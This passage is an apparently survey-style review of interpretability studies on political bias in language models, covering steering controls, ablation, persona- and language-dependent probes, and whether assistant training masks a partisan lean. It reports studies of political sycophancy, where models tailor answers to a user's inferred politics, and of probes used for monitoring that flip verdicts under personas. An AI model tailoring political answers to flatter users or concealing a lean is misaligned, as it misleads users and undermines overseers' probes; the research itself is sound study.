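In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues tested how models under emotional steering answer the Wahl-O-Mat, a German political questionnaire that matches voters with parties. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers did not vary on 89 percent of the items, and Gemma 2 9B's did not vary on 95 percent. When these models' answers stay the same, it is hard to tell whether a weaker underlying tendency has changed.

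Steering Mistral 7B toward positive emotions moved its answers on individual policies to the left, and steering it toward negative emotions moved them to the right. But its ranking of the parties stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions. The ranking depends on agreement across the whole questionnaire, so a few changed answers may not alter the order.

Hollbeck and colleagues also pushed Mistral along a direction for moral reasoning, which contrasts duties with consequences. This changed its answers to moral dilemmas as expected but had no such effect on its political answers. It is therefore less likely that a push along just any meaningful direction would have changed the questionnaire answers.

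The emotion result is awkward for the political experiments, because Kim and colleagues' direction may have worked partly through tone, as their coloured essay on immigration suggested. If $e$ is an emotion direction of length one, a researcher could remove it from the political direction by computing

$$u' = u - (u \cdot e)\,e$$

and steer again with $u'$, rescaled to the original length. If the essays stopped changing their positions, much of the political effect would have come from the emotion.

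### Would a random push do the same?

Any large change to a model's internal signal disturbs the model, and a balanced answer may be easy to shift to one side. Researchers can check whether this explains a result by changing the signal by the same amount in a random direction.

*Hidden Commitment* (2026) got a clean result when it steered which of two documents a Qwen model relied on for its answer. Without steering, the model used the second document 51.5 percent of the time. Pushing one way along the chosen direction raised this to 74.7 percent, and pushing the other way lowered it to 32.2 percent. Pushing along a matched random direction left it between 51.0 and 52.3 percent.

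Random pushes can also change a model's output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction reduced a targeted outcome, labelled "social", by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at twice that strength. The probe's direction had a much larger effect, raising the outcome by 23.7 and 33.9 points relative to the random push, or lowering it by 17.8 and 24.9 with the sign reversed. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that random pushes could make some larger Qwen models drift from Chinese towards English. It recommends comparing a direction's effect with the model's general sensitivity to disturbance.

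None of the four main political studies reports this control in its main experiments.

| Study | Random push of the same size | Ablation | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | No | No | Ratings of 1,134 essays |
| Hu and colleagues | Not in the main text | Not in the main text | Sample answers and likely next words |
| Tam | No | Yes | Examples from 150 prompts |
| Zhang | No | No | Judgements, votes and rated rewrites |

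Kim and colleagues shuffled the lawmakers' scores only to test the accuracy of their probes. Their steering results are probably not just the effect of a general disturbance, because pushing the internal signal in opposite directions moved the text in opposite directions. But a random direction could also do this if it happened to affect tone or agreement. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports successful political steering in several languages, which makes pure accident even less likely.

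A single random direction is also a weak comparison, since a model with thousands of dimensions may be insensitive to most directions. Steering along 99 random directions would show whether the political direction has a larger effect than all of them. If it were no different from a random direction, that would happen only 1 percent of the time. A stricter control would use directions from probes trained on shuffled labels, or directions for real but non-political properties such as formality.

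Even a matched push changes two things, the activation's length and the way it points. For a direction of length one,

$$\lVert h + \alpha u \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + 2\alpha\,(h \cdot u) + \alpha^2$$

If $h$ is nearly at right angles to $u$, a push along $u$ that is 30 percent as long as $h$ turns $h$ by about 17 degrees and makes it about 4 percent longer. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separates these effects by comparing methods that change the angle, the length or both, while matching how strongly the concept is expressed under each method. It also measures whether steering makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The coherence ratings for the steered essays are the closest equivalent to this measure in the political studies.

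### Pushes the model could have produced itself

Adding a direction to a model's activations can change its output more than adding any of the random control directions does, even if that direction plays no role in the model's normal behaviour. If the change moves the activations far outside their usual range, later layers may respond in ways they never do normally.

Tam's pushes may have been this large. In *The Neutral Mask*, the average scores of Democratic and Republican tweets were 0.166 apart along the partisan direction. Tam's smallest push, 15 percent of the activation's length, would exceed that gap if the activation were longer than about 1.1. Activations in the middle of such a model are probably several times longer than that, in which case even the smallest push moved the model much further than the gap between the two parties' average tweets.

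A safer intervention takes its size from real text. Let $h$ be the activation for the text being steered and $h_R$ the activation for a real Republican text. The researcher replaces only the score along $u$:

$$h' = h + (u \cdot h_R - u \cdot h)\,u$$

The new score is one the model produces on its own, though its combination with the rest of the activation may still be unusual. If this swap alone changed the model's position, it would be better evidence that the model normally uses the direction.

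### When ablation leaves a lean

Ablation avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require choosing an arbitrary strength. In Tam's tests, removing the partisan direction had mixed results. The model gave a plain description of Bernie Sanders's career and a balanced answer about the minimum wage. But it continued "Medicare for All would" with "a step back for patient care", and it still produced arguments against repealing Obamacare.

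Tam offers three explanations, which could all be true. The lean may be spread throughout the model's weights, partisanship may occupy more than one direction, or later layers may rebuild the signal from other information.

Removing the probe's direction $w$ should leave some party information behind. A logistic probe has nothing to learn only if the average activations of the two parties are the same. Removing $w$ makes them the same only if $w$ points along the difference between those averages. Tam's probe separated the parties far better than the difference between averages did, so the two directions cannot be the same. Training a new probe on the ablated activations would show how much information was left.

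Ablation also sets the score to zero, which isn't neutral for prompts like the unfinished sentences in *The Neutral Mask*. Removing the direction may therefore push the model to the left on these prompts. Setting the score to the average for neutral prompts in the same format would avoid this.

If a political lean remains after ablation, the direction may still have mattered, because the model may have other ways to produce the same answer. A lean that disappears would be stronger evidence that the direction mattered, provided that removing random directions had no similar effect and the model otherwise worked normally. Without the unmodified completions, we can't tell from Tam's examples which leans the ablation weakened.

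### Tailoring answers to the user

Tam also concludes that a model infers its user's politics and shapes its answers to match. The steering experiment did not test this, because Tam supplied the partisan signal directly and did not vary who the user was in the prompts. The results show that a model would write differently if its activations moved along this direction, but not that a user's identity moves them that way.

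Other experiments, including those by Timoneda and by Törnberg and Schimmel, show some models changing their political answers to suit the user. It is still unclear whether the direction learned from tweets causes this. To test it, a researcher could introduce the user as a Democrat or a Republican, measure how the scores and answers change, and repeat the test with the direction ablated.

Suppose telling the model that the user is a Republican reduces the share of Democratic-leaning answers from 75 to 35 percent, but only from 75 to 65 percent after ablating the direction. The shift would shrink from 40 points to 10, so about three-quarters of the tailoring would depend on that direction. Ablating a random direction should leave the 40-point shift almost intact.

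## Does the signal keep its meaning when the role, country or language changes?

When researchers tell a model that the user is a Republican and then measure its score on a political direction, they assume that the direction still means what it did before. Anyone who uses a probe to take measurements in a new context, such as a role, a long conversation or another language, makes the same assumption.

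If a text's score $w \cdot h$ changes between contexts, the text's representation may have moved along an unchanged axis. For example, a claim about voter fraud might move from "false" towards "true" when the model plays a conservative. Alternatively, the model may now represent the property along a different direction, so that $w$ measures something else.

Researchers can tell these apart with anchors, which are statements whose political position shouldn't depend on the context. For example, "Taxes should be increased on the rich to provide for the poor" is a left-wing statement no matter who reads it. The axis has stayed the same if the old probe still separates left-wing anchors from right-wing ones in the new context, and it has moved if only a newly trained probe can.

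### One sentence in the system prompt

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, gave Llama 3.1 8B four system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation). Two assigned a political persona: "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" and "Respond as an American conservative Republican". The two neutral baselines were an empty system prompt and "Respond as a helpful AI assistant".

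The researchers started with the 10,000 most common English words and removed stop words and the words they needed to build axes, which left 9,493. Under each system prompt, they put every word into five short prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the residual stream at the last token. Most of their results come from layer 24 of 32.

They then built 33 semantic axes, including good–bad, soft–hard and liberal–conservative. Each axis is the average difference in activations within ten pairs of opposites, the same calculation as in contrastive activation addition. A word's position on an axis is the cosine similarity between its activation and the axis. The researchers recomputed the word activations and the axes for each prompt.

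With no system prompt, a word's position between "liberal" and "conservative" was unrelated to its position between "good" and "bad" ($r = 0.02$). The helpful-assistant prompt produced a weak correlation (0.21). Words closer to "liberal" tended to be closer to "good" under the liberal persona (0.75), as did words closer to "conservative" under the conservative persona (0.79).

The angles between the axes changed too. The liberal end of the political axis had a cosine similarity of 0.39 with "good" under the liberal persona and -0.47 under the conservative one. Other changes match familiar political differences. For example, "hard" had a similarity of 0.39 with "conservative" under the conservative persona and 0.08 under the liberal one.

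Other models changed in much the same way. For each of the 528 pairs of axes, the researchers subtracted the similarity under the conservative persona from the similarity under the liberal one. These differences correlated at 0.84 on average between eight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

Kozlowski and colleagues also compared the models with partisan text. They trained separate word2vec models on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, with about 69 million tokens per side. Word2vec is an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector. The differences between the liberal and conservative vectors correlated at 0.64 on average with the differences between the personas.

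Partisan loyalty may account for much of this agreement, since almost any partisan source will treat its own side as good. The liberal–conservative axis changed far more than any other and appears in 32 of the 528 pairs, and large changes in a few pairs can dominate a correlation. Repeating the comparison without that axis would show how far the agreement extends to other ideas, such as toughness or individualism.

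### Did the axis turn, or did the words move?

A persona that added the same vector $p$ to every activation could not have changed the axes, because $p$ cancels in the difference between the activations of two opposites, $h(\text{pos})$ and $h(\text{neg})$:

$$(h(\text{pos}) + p) - (h(\text{neg}) + p) = h(\text{pos}) - h(\text{neg})$$

So some words must have moved relative to others. That doesn't require the good–bad axis to move. Suppose a persona shifts each word along a fixed good–bad direction $g$ according to how much that persona approves of it. The liberal persona would move liberal words towards "good" and conservative words towards "bad". If $a$ is the original liberal–conservative axis, the new one is $a + k\,g$, where $k$ is the gap in approval. With $a$ and $g$ at right angles and both of length one,

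$$\cos(a + k\,g,\; g) = \frac{k}{\sqrt{1 + k^2}}$$

A $k$ of 0.42 gives the liberal persona's 0.39, and a $k$ of -0.53 gives the conservative persona's -0.47, so a fixed scale of approval could produce both results. The political axis would still turn, by about 23 degrees under the liberal persona and 28 degrees in the opposite direction under the conservative one, but only because each persona likes or dislikes the words that make up the axis. A political probe from one persona should then partly work under the other.

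A steering experiment also suggests that the liberal and conservative personas share much of their structure. Kozlowski and colleagues pushed activations along one axis and measured how the model's ratings of 1,000 words changed on another, for all 1,056 ordered pairs of axes. They then tested how well the angles between the axes predicted these side effects. For the liberal persona, the correlation was 0.59 with its own angles and 0.44 with the conservative persona's. For the conservative persona, it was 0.74 with its own angles and 0.57 with the liberal persona's. Each persona's own angles predicted the side effects better, but the other persona's angles still predicted them fairly well.

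### Truth probes that change their verdict

In the study's most useful test for monitoring, Kozlowski and colleagues kept the probes fixed. Without a system prompt, they trained truth classifiers on uncontroversial statements from Wikipedia articles, and morality classifiers on everyday actions such as lying to a supervisor about being sick. One kind of classifier was an ordinary linear probe, another used eight SAE features, and the third combined the activations of words such as "true" and "false".

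Without a persona, the truth classifiers were 94 to 99 percent accurate on ordinary statements left out of training, and the morality classifiers were about 99 percent accurate. Accuracy stayed high under both personas, except that the SAE-based truth classifier fell from 97 to 88 percent under the conservative persona.

The results were different for contested statements, which the researchers tested with 360 claims on subjects such as election integrity and climate change. They expected liberals to endorse half of the claims and conservatives to endorse the other half. With no persona, the linear probe gave the typical liberal claim an 86 percent probability of being true. This rose to 98 percent under the liberal persona and fell well below 50 percent under the conservative one. For actions that conservatives typically defend, the median probability of "acceptable" ranged across classifiers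 from 3 to 21 percent under the liberal persona and from 67 to 97 percent under the conservative one.

The probes still sorted the ordinary statements correctly, which is consistent with a stable axis along which the persona moved the contested claims. It is less clear what that axis measures. The researchers read the activations just before the model replied, so the "truth" probe may have been detecting what the current persona was about to assert. The model's answers fit this interpretation, since it rarely denied climate change even as a conservative, and the probes still classified many conservative claims as untrue under that persona.

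This creates a problem for left–right probes. By default, the model tends to endorse liberal claims, so in training data without personas, left-wing texts are often also texts the model approves of. Suppose a probe's score is

$$\text{score} = \text{position} + m \times \text{approval}$$

where position is 1 for left and -1 for right, and approval is 1 or -1. With $m = 0.5$, a left-wing text scores 1.5 by default and 0.5 when the model plays a conservative who rejects it. The probe would report a move to the right, even though the text had not changed. If $m$ were greater than 1, the probe would put the text on the wrong side altogether. Including both personas in the training data would help, because approval would no longer predict which side a text is on.

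### Directions that flip during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar remedy for factuality, but it was not enough. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, filled in each possible answer, and trained a linear probe to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two inverted answers. On new science questions, the probe then scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

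The probe had perhaps learned which answer the situation called for, which is usually the factual one. The researchers therefore retrained it on a mixture of normal and opposite-day examples. They measured whether it still had the answers the right way round with a margin,

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^{-}$ is the non-factual one. A negative margin means that the probe has them backwards.

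The researchers replayed two scripted conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. One was about the model's consciousness. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same throughout on general questions but became negative on questions about the conversation's subject. Gemma's answers changed as well. Its accuracy fell from 77.8 percent to zero on the chakra questions but was still 95 percent on general factual questions.

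The scores depended more on whether the model was taking part in the conversation than on the subject. In a script given to Gemma, two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, and the scores flipped back and forth as each side spoke. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. The scores changed somewhat less in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma than in the largest one, and hardly at all in a 4-billion-parameter version, so results from small models may understate the problem.

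The stable scores on general questions again suggest that the axis kept its meaning and particular statements moved along it. But a steering test gave some evidence that a direction's effect can change. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made the model answer "yes" more often in an empty context. Steering along the same direction made it answer "no" more often after the chakra conversation, but the effect did not reverse after the consciousness conversation. The two results don't contradict each other, because this direction came from the token before the answer and was not the one used to calculate the margins.

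The researchers tested only a few conversations, and none was about politics. But a similar flip could easily occur when a user asks a model to argue for a wealth tax and then to rebut its own argument. A probe applied to the last turn would then mostly reflect the side the model was asked to argue.

### The user's politics, or agreement with the user?

When a user's politics affect an answer, the model may have guessed what the user believes, agreed with what the user said, or done both. Agreement alone doesn't show that the model represents the user's politics, because the model can just repeat an opinion the user stated.

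*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) varies the user's opinion and identity independently. When the user gives only an identity label, the model has to infer the opinion before it can agree with it. The study found that assigning the model a persona changed its baseline stance considerably but had less effect on how it responded to users. A role and a user's identity may therefore need separate tests. *Framing the Narrative* tested subtler cues than labels and found that politically loaded terms and premises shifted the stances of ten models across three countries.

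Some agreement seems not to depend on who the user is. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features linked to a model's recognition that it is addressing someone. When they strengthened one of these features in the instruct version of Gemma 2 9B, the model abandoned correct answers 85 percent of the time when challenged, up from 75 percent. The base model's rate did not rise. The researchers also trained a base model to talk to "John" instead of "user", and it was about as sycophantic towards people with other names as towards John.

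An ablation that reduces agreement could therefore have weakened a general tendency to please whoever the model is talking to. That tendency alone can't explain why GPT-5.5 gave liberals and conservatives different answers on abortion, since it was talking directly to the user in both cases. The model must also use information about each user's beliefs.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) shows how hard it is to isolate a model's information about the user. The researchers swapped activations at a late layer between prompts with and without a user's opinion. Inserting activations from the prompt without the opinion reduced sycophancy, by 36 percent in a Llama model, and the reverse swap increased it. So the activations at that layer affect the answer. But by a late layer they may already contain the answer, in which case we learn little from the swap about how the model represents the user.

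The most detailed measurements of how user identity changes activations concern race, gender and age. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in small cues, such as slang or a mention of a holiday. Every conversation ended with the same request for five film recommendations. For each pair, they computed

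$$s = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{cued}} - h_{\text{neutral}} \rVert}{\lVert h_{\text{query}} \rVert}$$

where $h_{\text{query}}$ is the activation for the final request alone. They averaged this over the layers that carried the cue's effect.

When the activations changed more, the recommended films also changed more, with correlations of up to 0.87 across the 50 pairs in a condition. Cues suggesting that the user was Black or a child shifted the recommendations in all five models. Cues suggesting a white user did so in none, and the correlations for those cues were weak, as expected when the recommendations barely vary. The stronger evidence is causal, since removing the direction associated with a cue reduced the cue's influence on some models, often by more than telling the model to ignore demographics did.

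The same design would work for politics with two changes. The first is to compare the scores $w \cdot h$ for matched Democratic and Republican users. Because $s$ is the length of a difference, it has no sign, so it could show that a cue changed the activations but not whether it moved them left or right. The second is to take care with ablation, because political cues often overlap with cues about age, race or religion. Yan and colleagues could remove one cue's influence without disturbing another's only in some models and for some attributes.

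To check whether a probe detects the model's guess about the user or its agreement with them, the researchers could have the Republican and the Democratic user both ask a question that gives the model nothing to agree with, such as the boiling point of water. If the probe could still tell the two users apart at the end of that question, it would be detecting something about the user. Each user could then paste in a speech from the other party. The probe's output should match the user's party if the probe represents the user, and the speaker's party if it works like Tam's probe on tweets.

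The wording just before the measurement matters too. *Reading Between the Prompts* added the text "I think the [attribute] of this user is", with the attribute filled in, before reading the activations. Its probes identified the user's demographic group with 100 percent accuracy within the first half of the layers. But the added text prompts the model to guess, so the result doesn't show that the model makes the same guess while answering an ordinary question.

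### From Congress to the European Parliament

Nourji tested whether the attention heads that predict ideology in Congress also predict it in the European Parliament. The European data cover 695 members from 15 countries who served between 1999 and 2004. Their scores come from applying a method like DW-NOMINATE to European votes, and the first dimension runs from left to right. The prompt was the same as for Congress except for the year and the name of the institution.

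Nourji trained new probes on the European members, then ranked all the heads by how well they predicted ideology in each legislature. The last column shows the correlation between the two rankings.

| Model | Best head, 116th Congress | Best head, European Parliament | Similarity of head rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.854 | 0.415 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.881 | 0.667 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.833 | 0.458 | 0.88 |

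Predictions were much weaker for Europe. Nourji suggests that the training text may contain less about individual European politicians, or may cover them in languages other than English. The party systems also differ. A probe can reach about 0.75 in Congress by separating two parties, but in Europe it has to order several political groups. The age of the data isn't the main reason, since the same models did well on Congresses from the same period.

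The similar rankings show that the information is in the same places, but its form could differ. One head could represent American and European ideology along perpendicular directions and still rank first for both. Applying the weights from Congress directly to European politicians would test this. The two sets of scores come from separate votes, so only the order of the predictions would be meaningful.

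Some heads may also rank highly because they carry information about any named person. As a control, Nourji used a prompt to reverse the letters of American politicians' names. The resulting head rankings correlated at 0.48 to 0.62 with those from the political prompts, so names explain part of the similarity. But this control changed the task as well as removing the politics. A closer comparison would keep the original prompts and predict a non-political fact, such as the politicians' ages. Nourji also cautions that the probes show where ideology can be read but don't establish that the shared heads affect what the model writes.

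In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) covered six national elections. They trained a probe for each party on its published positions and found the MLP neurons whose output vectors pointed most nearly in the probe's direction or its opposite. They kept a neuron only if reversing its contribution made the party's name less likely as the next word. Then they gave the model descriptions of voters and recorded how strongly each description activated each party's selected neurons.

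Across seven models, these neuron activations often matched real election surveys better than the model's own predicted votes did, although the gains varied by country and party. Each neuron's output vector is the same for every voter, and only its strength changes. The directions are therefore stable, but their meaning may not be, because later layers can respond differently to the same vector in different contexts. Ball and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each party, so their results don't show whether one left–right axis covers all six countries.

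### English directions in other languages

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* gave the Political Compass Test to seven models in 14 languages, with 11 versions of the instructions in each language. Every model's scores differed significantly between languages. English answers were usually among the most left-libertarian, while Turkish and Slovenian answers were often closer to the centre or further right.

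Larger models generally had more language pairs with significantly different scores, which the study interprets as a sign of more finely differentiated political representations. In the Aya models, for example, the number rose from 28 to 53 of the 91 pairs on the social axis. Yet the study also describes the larger Aya model as placing nearly all languages in a tight cluster. When a model's answers vary less between instructions, more language pairs can differ significantly even if the gaps between languages shrink. The count may therefore measure consistency as much as political difference.

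The study then trained probes on English liberal and conservative texts in Llama 3.1 8B. The probe on the best attention head reached 90 percent accuracy. The researchers steered the model with the difference between the two sides' average activations in the 256 most predictive heads. This English direction also shifted the model's answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, so the languages share part of what it affects.

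Steering also produced many invalid answers. At the main strength, steering Turkish answers in the liberal direction raised the average number of invalid answers from 0.6 to 32.8 of the 62 propositions. Steering Romanian answers in the conservative direction raised it from 2.9 to 25.6. If a missing answer adds no points, losing many answers from a left-libertarian model moves its score towards the test's starting values, which are slightly right and authoritarian. This could account for some of the apparent shift in Romanian. Comparing only the propositions the model answered before and after steering would remove the problem.

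*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) found fewer differences between languages than the 14-language study. It tested 15 models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and kept the six whose answers were reasonably consistent. The models' overall stance did not differ significantly between English and the other languages, although answers in German, Spanish and Italian favoured environmental protection more strongly. The two studies' results differ partly because the 14-language study included Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian, which stood out most there and were not tested here.

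The researchers then trained two models towards the left or the right, using only English statements from party manifestos. Answers in all five languages shifted almost equally. This is good evidence that political training in one language changes something the languages share, but Weeber and colleagues did not examine activations or establish the mechanism.

Languages other than the widely used European ones may share a political direction less closely. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) built political steering vectors from contrastive pairs in several languages. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) found that separate vectors for each language reduced bias unevenly, mainly in Asian languages with little training text. Mapping the languages into a common space and applying one direction there gave more consistent results. The political axis may point in a slightly different direction in each language,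 and the mapping may correct for this. Or the separate vectors may have been poor estimates, and combining the languages provided more data.

To help decide whether an English probe keeps its meaning in Turkish, a researcher could apply it to matched left-wing and right-wing statements translated into Turkish, and compare the results with those of a probe trained in Turkish. If the English probe ordered the statements correctly but gave neutral Turkish text a score of 0.2 instead of 0, only its zero point would have moved, and subtracting 0.2 would correct the readings. If the English probe got the order wrong and the Turkish one got it right, adjusting the zero point would not help, and an audit in Turkish would need its own probe.

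## Does a neutral answer mean a neutral model?

Unlike a new role or language, which changes a model's input, training changes the model itself. The training that turns a base model into an assistant usually makes its political answers more balanced. Gemma, for example, never took a side on abortion with Timoneda's scripted users. Such a model may have no lean, or it may have one that its answers don't show. To find out, researchers have traced where a model's political content comes from and compared models before and after assistant training.

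### Politics in the training data

A base model can learn about left and right only from text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.4 million documents from the training data of three families of open models. Two language models then classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training data | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
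|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, assistant training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | OLMo 3, assistant training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every collection. The imbalance is greatest in the data for assistant training, although that data contains less political text overall. The true gap may be wider, because the classifier missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones in a test on news. Still, the Dolma 3 sample had 10,260 right-leaning documents out of fewer than half a million, so training on the full collection exposes a model to both sides' arguments many times.

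The two sides also tend to write about different topics. The left-leaning documents often covered minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while the right-leaning ones often covered taxation, Christianity and gun laws. A model can therefore learn to associate topics with sides before anyone trains a probe on it.

The researchers also compared the models' political positions with those in their training data. They measured how far the training documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter migration rules, and gave the models 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. Across the eight policies, a model's positions correlated with those in its own training data at 0.88 on average. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already above 0.9 before assistant training and reached 0.96 after the first stage of that training.

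That doesn't prove that each model got its positions from its own data. The four pre-training collections correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match another model's data about as well. There was also no right-leaning collection to compare them with. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) made a narrower comparison, between eight models' views on US Supreme Court cases and those in five pre-training collections and a survey of people. Ceron and colleagues cite it as further evidence of a strong link to the training data, but it also shows only a correlation.

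### Learning to be neutral

Assistant training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference training, it learns to produce answers that people, or a model used in their place, rate more highly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form of preference training.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models through both stages with 550 questions on 11 topics. GPT-4o labelled the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. The researchers fine-tuned the same small Llama base model on two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with a ChatGPT model, and 72.3 percent of its relevant examples were neutral. Alpaca is synthetic, and 67 percent of its relevant examples were supportive. On immigration, WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38 within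 roughly the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

So neutrality is not an automatic result of assistant training. It depends on the answers that the model imitates.

Preference training on two standard datasets changed the models less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, though one method reduced neutral answers on climate change by 0.24. They attribute the small changes to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take similar stances. When they built a dataset whose paired answers took opposite sides, one method changed the model a lot, but another still barely changed it.

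A model can also learn to give neutral answers without losing its lean. Suppose that each answer is left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with probabilities

$$P(\text{left}) \propto e^{a}, \qquad P(\text{right}) \propto e^{-a}, \qquad P(\text{neutral}) \propto e^{n}$$

where $a$ is the lean and $n$ is the pull towards neutrality. With $a = 1$, left-leaning answers are about 7.4 times as common as right-leaning ones, whatever the value of $n$. If training raises $n$ from 0 to 5, the share of neutral answers goes from 24 to 98 percent while the lean stays the same. A model with no lean and the same $n$ would be neutral 99 percent of the time, so the two would be very hard to tell apart from their answers.

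Some evidence fits this picture. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) asked models about politicians' social media posts in five different wordings, with "neutral" and "not sure" among the options. Instruct models chose "neutral" more often than their base versions did. The share rose from 3.1 to 22.1 percent in a Gemma model, from 5.1 to 16.2 percent in a Qwen model and from 0 to 11.4 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers excluded the neutral and unsure answers, the instruct models were at least as consistent across the five wordings as the base models. In Llama, agreement rose from 70.1 to 73.9 percent. However, this measures only how consistently a model takes a side, and an instruct model may take a different side from its base version.

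It sometimes does. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo on seven political questions. The base models didn't answer yes or no when asked directly, so the study relied on examples in the prompt. Assistant training had a small or moderate effect on most scores but reversed several, including those of two Llama models on stay-at-home parenting. Where scores reversed, training changed $a$ as well as any pull towards neutrality.

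### The same model before and after

Tam's *The Neutral Mask*, from June 2026, looks for this pattern inside Llama 3.1 8B. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and instruct versions and examined their activations at layer 18. The range of scores along the partisan direction was more than four times as wide in the base model as in the instruct model. Across all the sentences, 706 SAE features were active in the base model and 244 in the instruct model. Five features with recognisable policy content fired occasionally in the base model and never in the instruct model.

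Tam then pushed both models along single features as they completed 12 prompts, including one about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in the federal government. Pushing the base model along feature 9036, associated with Republican attacks, produced text that called the programmes "a joke", while pushing it along feature 19268, associated with Democratic advocacy, produced text that called them a "moral imperative". The instruct model produced a balanced description both times.

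Tam concludes that assistant training leaves the partisan structure in place but cuts its connection to the output. If so, anything that restores the connection, such as a guess about the user's politics, could bring partisan text back. The general idea is plausible because Frank's experiments show that models can represent content that they leave out of their answers, but the evidence for Tam's specific claim is less secure.

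### Borrowed instruments

Tam trained the probe on the instruct model and warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan. This weakens the fourfold comparison, because if the base scores don't measure partisanship, their wider range doesn't show that the base model had more partisan variation than the instruct model. A range also depends only on the highest- and lowest-scoring sentences.

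Assistant training could make a model's activations more alike on any set of prompts, so even a real drop in spread along the partisan direction might have little to do with politics. Measuring the spread along some non-political directions, such as formality, would show whether it shrank more along the partisan direction than along the others.

The features have a similar problem. Their numbers match those in *The Amplifying Mirror*, for which Tam trained the autoencoder on the instruct model's activations for tweets, so Tam seems to have applied that same autoencoder to the base model. An autoencoder that fits poorly may spread an activation over many loosely matching features, which could inflate the count of 706. The poor fit could also explain why a feature for Democratic advocacy fired in the base model on prompts about breakfast and buying a car. But it can't easily explain why the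 policy features stopped firing in the instruct model, which the autoencoder should fit better.

The drop from 706 features to 244 means that the sentences share more features in the instruct model. The number of features active at a time is the same, because both models have 64 per prompt. That makes 5,376 across the 84 sentences, counting repeats, so each of the 706 features appears in about 8 sentences on average, and each of the 244 in about 22.

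At most 244 of the base model's 706 features could still have been active in the instruct model, so at least 462, or 65 percent, were no longer active. If we picked five of the 706 at random, all five would be among the inactive ones at least 12 percent of the time, or 39 percent if only half of the instruct model's features had also been active in the base model. The loss of five policy features is therefore weak evidence that training affected politics in particular.

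The autoencoder keeps only the 64 strongest features, so some of the silent features may have narrowly missed the cutoff. If features for a formal style became stronger, they could push a policy feature from 60th place to 70th without weakening it. Comparing feature strengths before the cutoff is applied would show whether this happened.

Prompt format may matter even more. An instruct model normally receives its prompt wrapped in chat markers, so the last token is always the same one, from the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A base model normally receives the bare sentence, which ends in a word such as "would" or "are". If Tam used each model's usual format, the instruct activations would be more alike across prompts for that reason alone. They would also be less like the tweet activations from which the dictionary learned its features.

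We can't tell from the printed answers which format Tam used. After "Abortion access in America should be", the instruct model starts over with "A highly debated and complex issue", as it might in a chat, but other answers continue the sentence. Giving both models the same bare text and reading the same token would remove the doubt.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) trained probes on the base models' own activations instead of using a borrowed probe. It looked for biases in which a cue in the prompt sways the answer. In the four model families other than Qwen, these probes had an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.61, compared with about 0.50 for shuffled labels. The study estimates that alignment training amplified the bias direction three- to fivefold.

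Training seems to have built up most of the structure here, whereas Tam describes structure that training left in place. Both could happen in one model, which would then give tailored answers to users who reveal their views and balanced answers to everyone else.

### How hard was the push?

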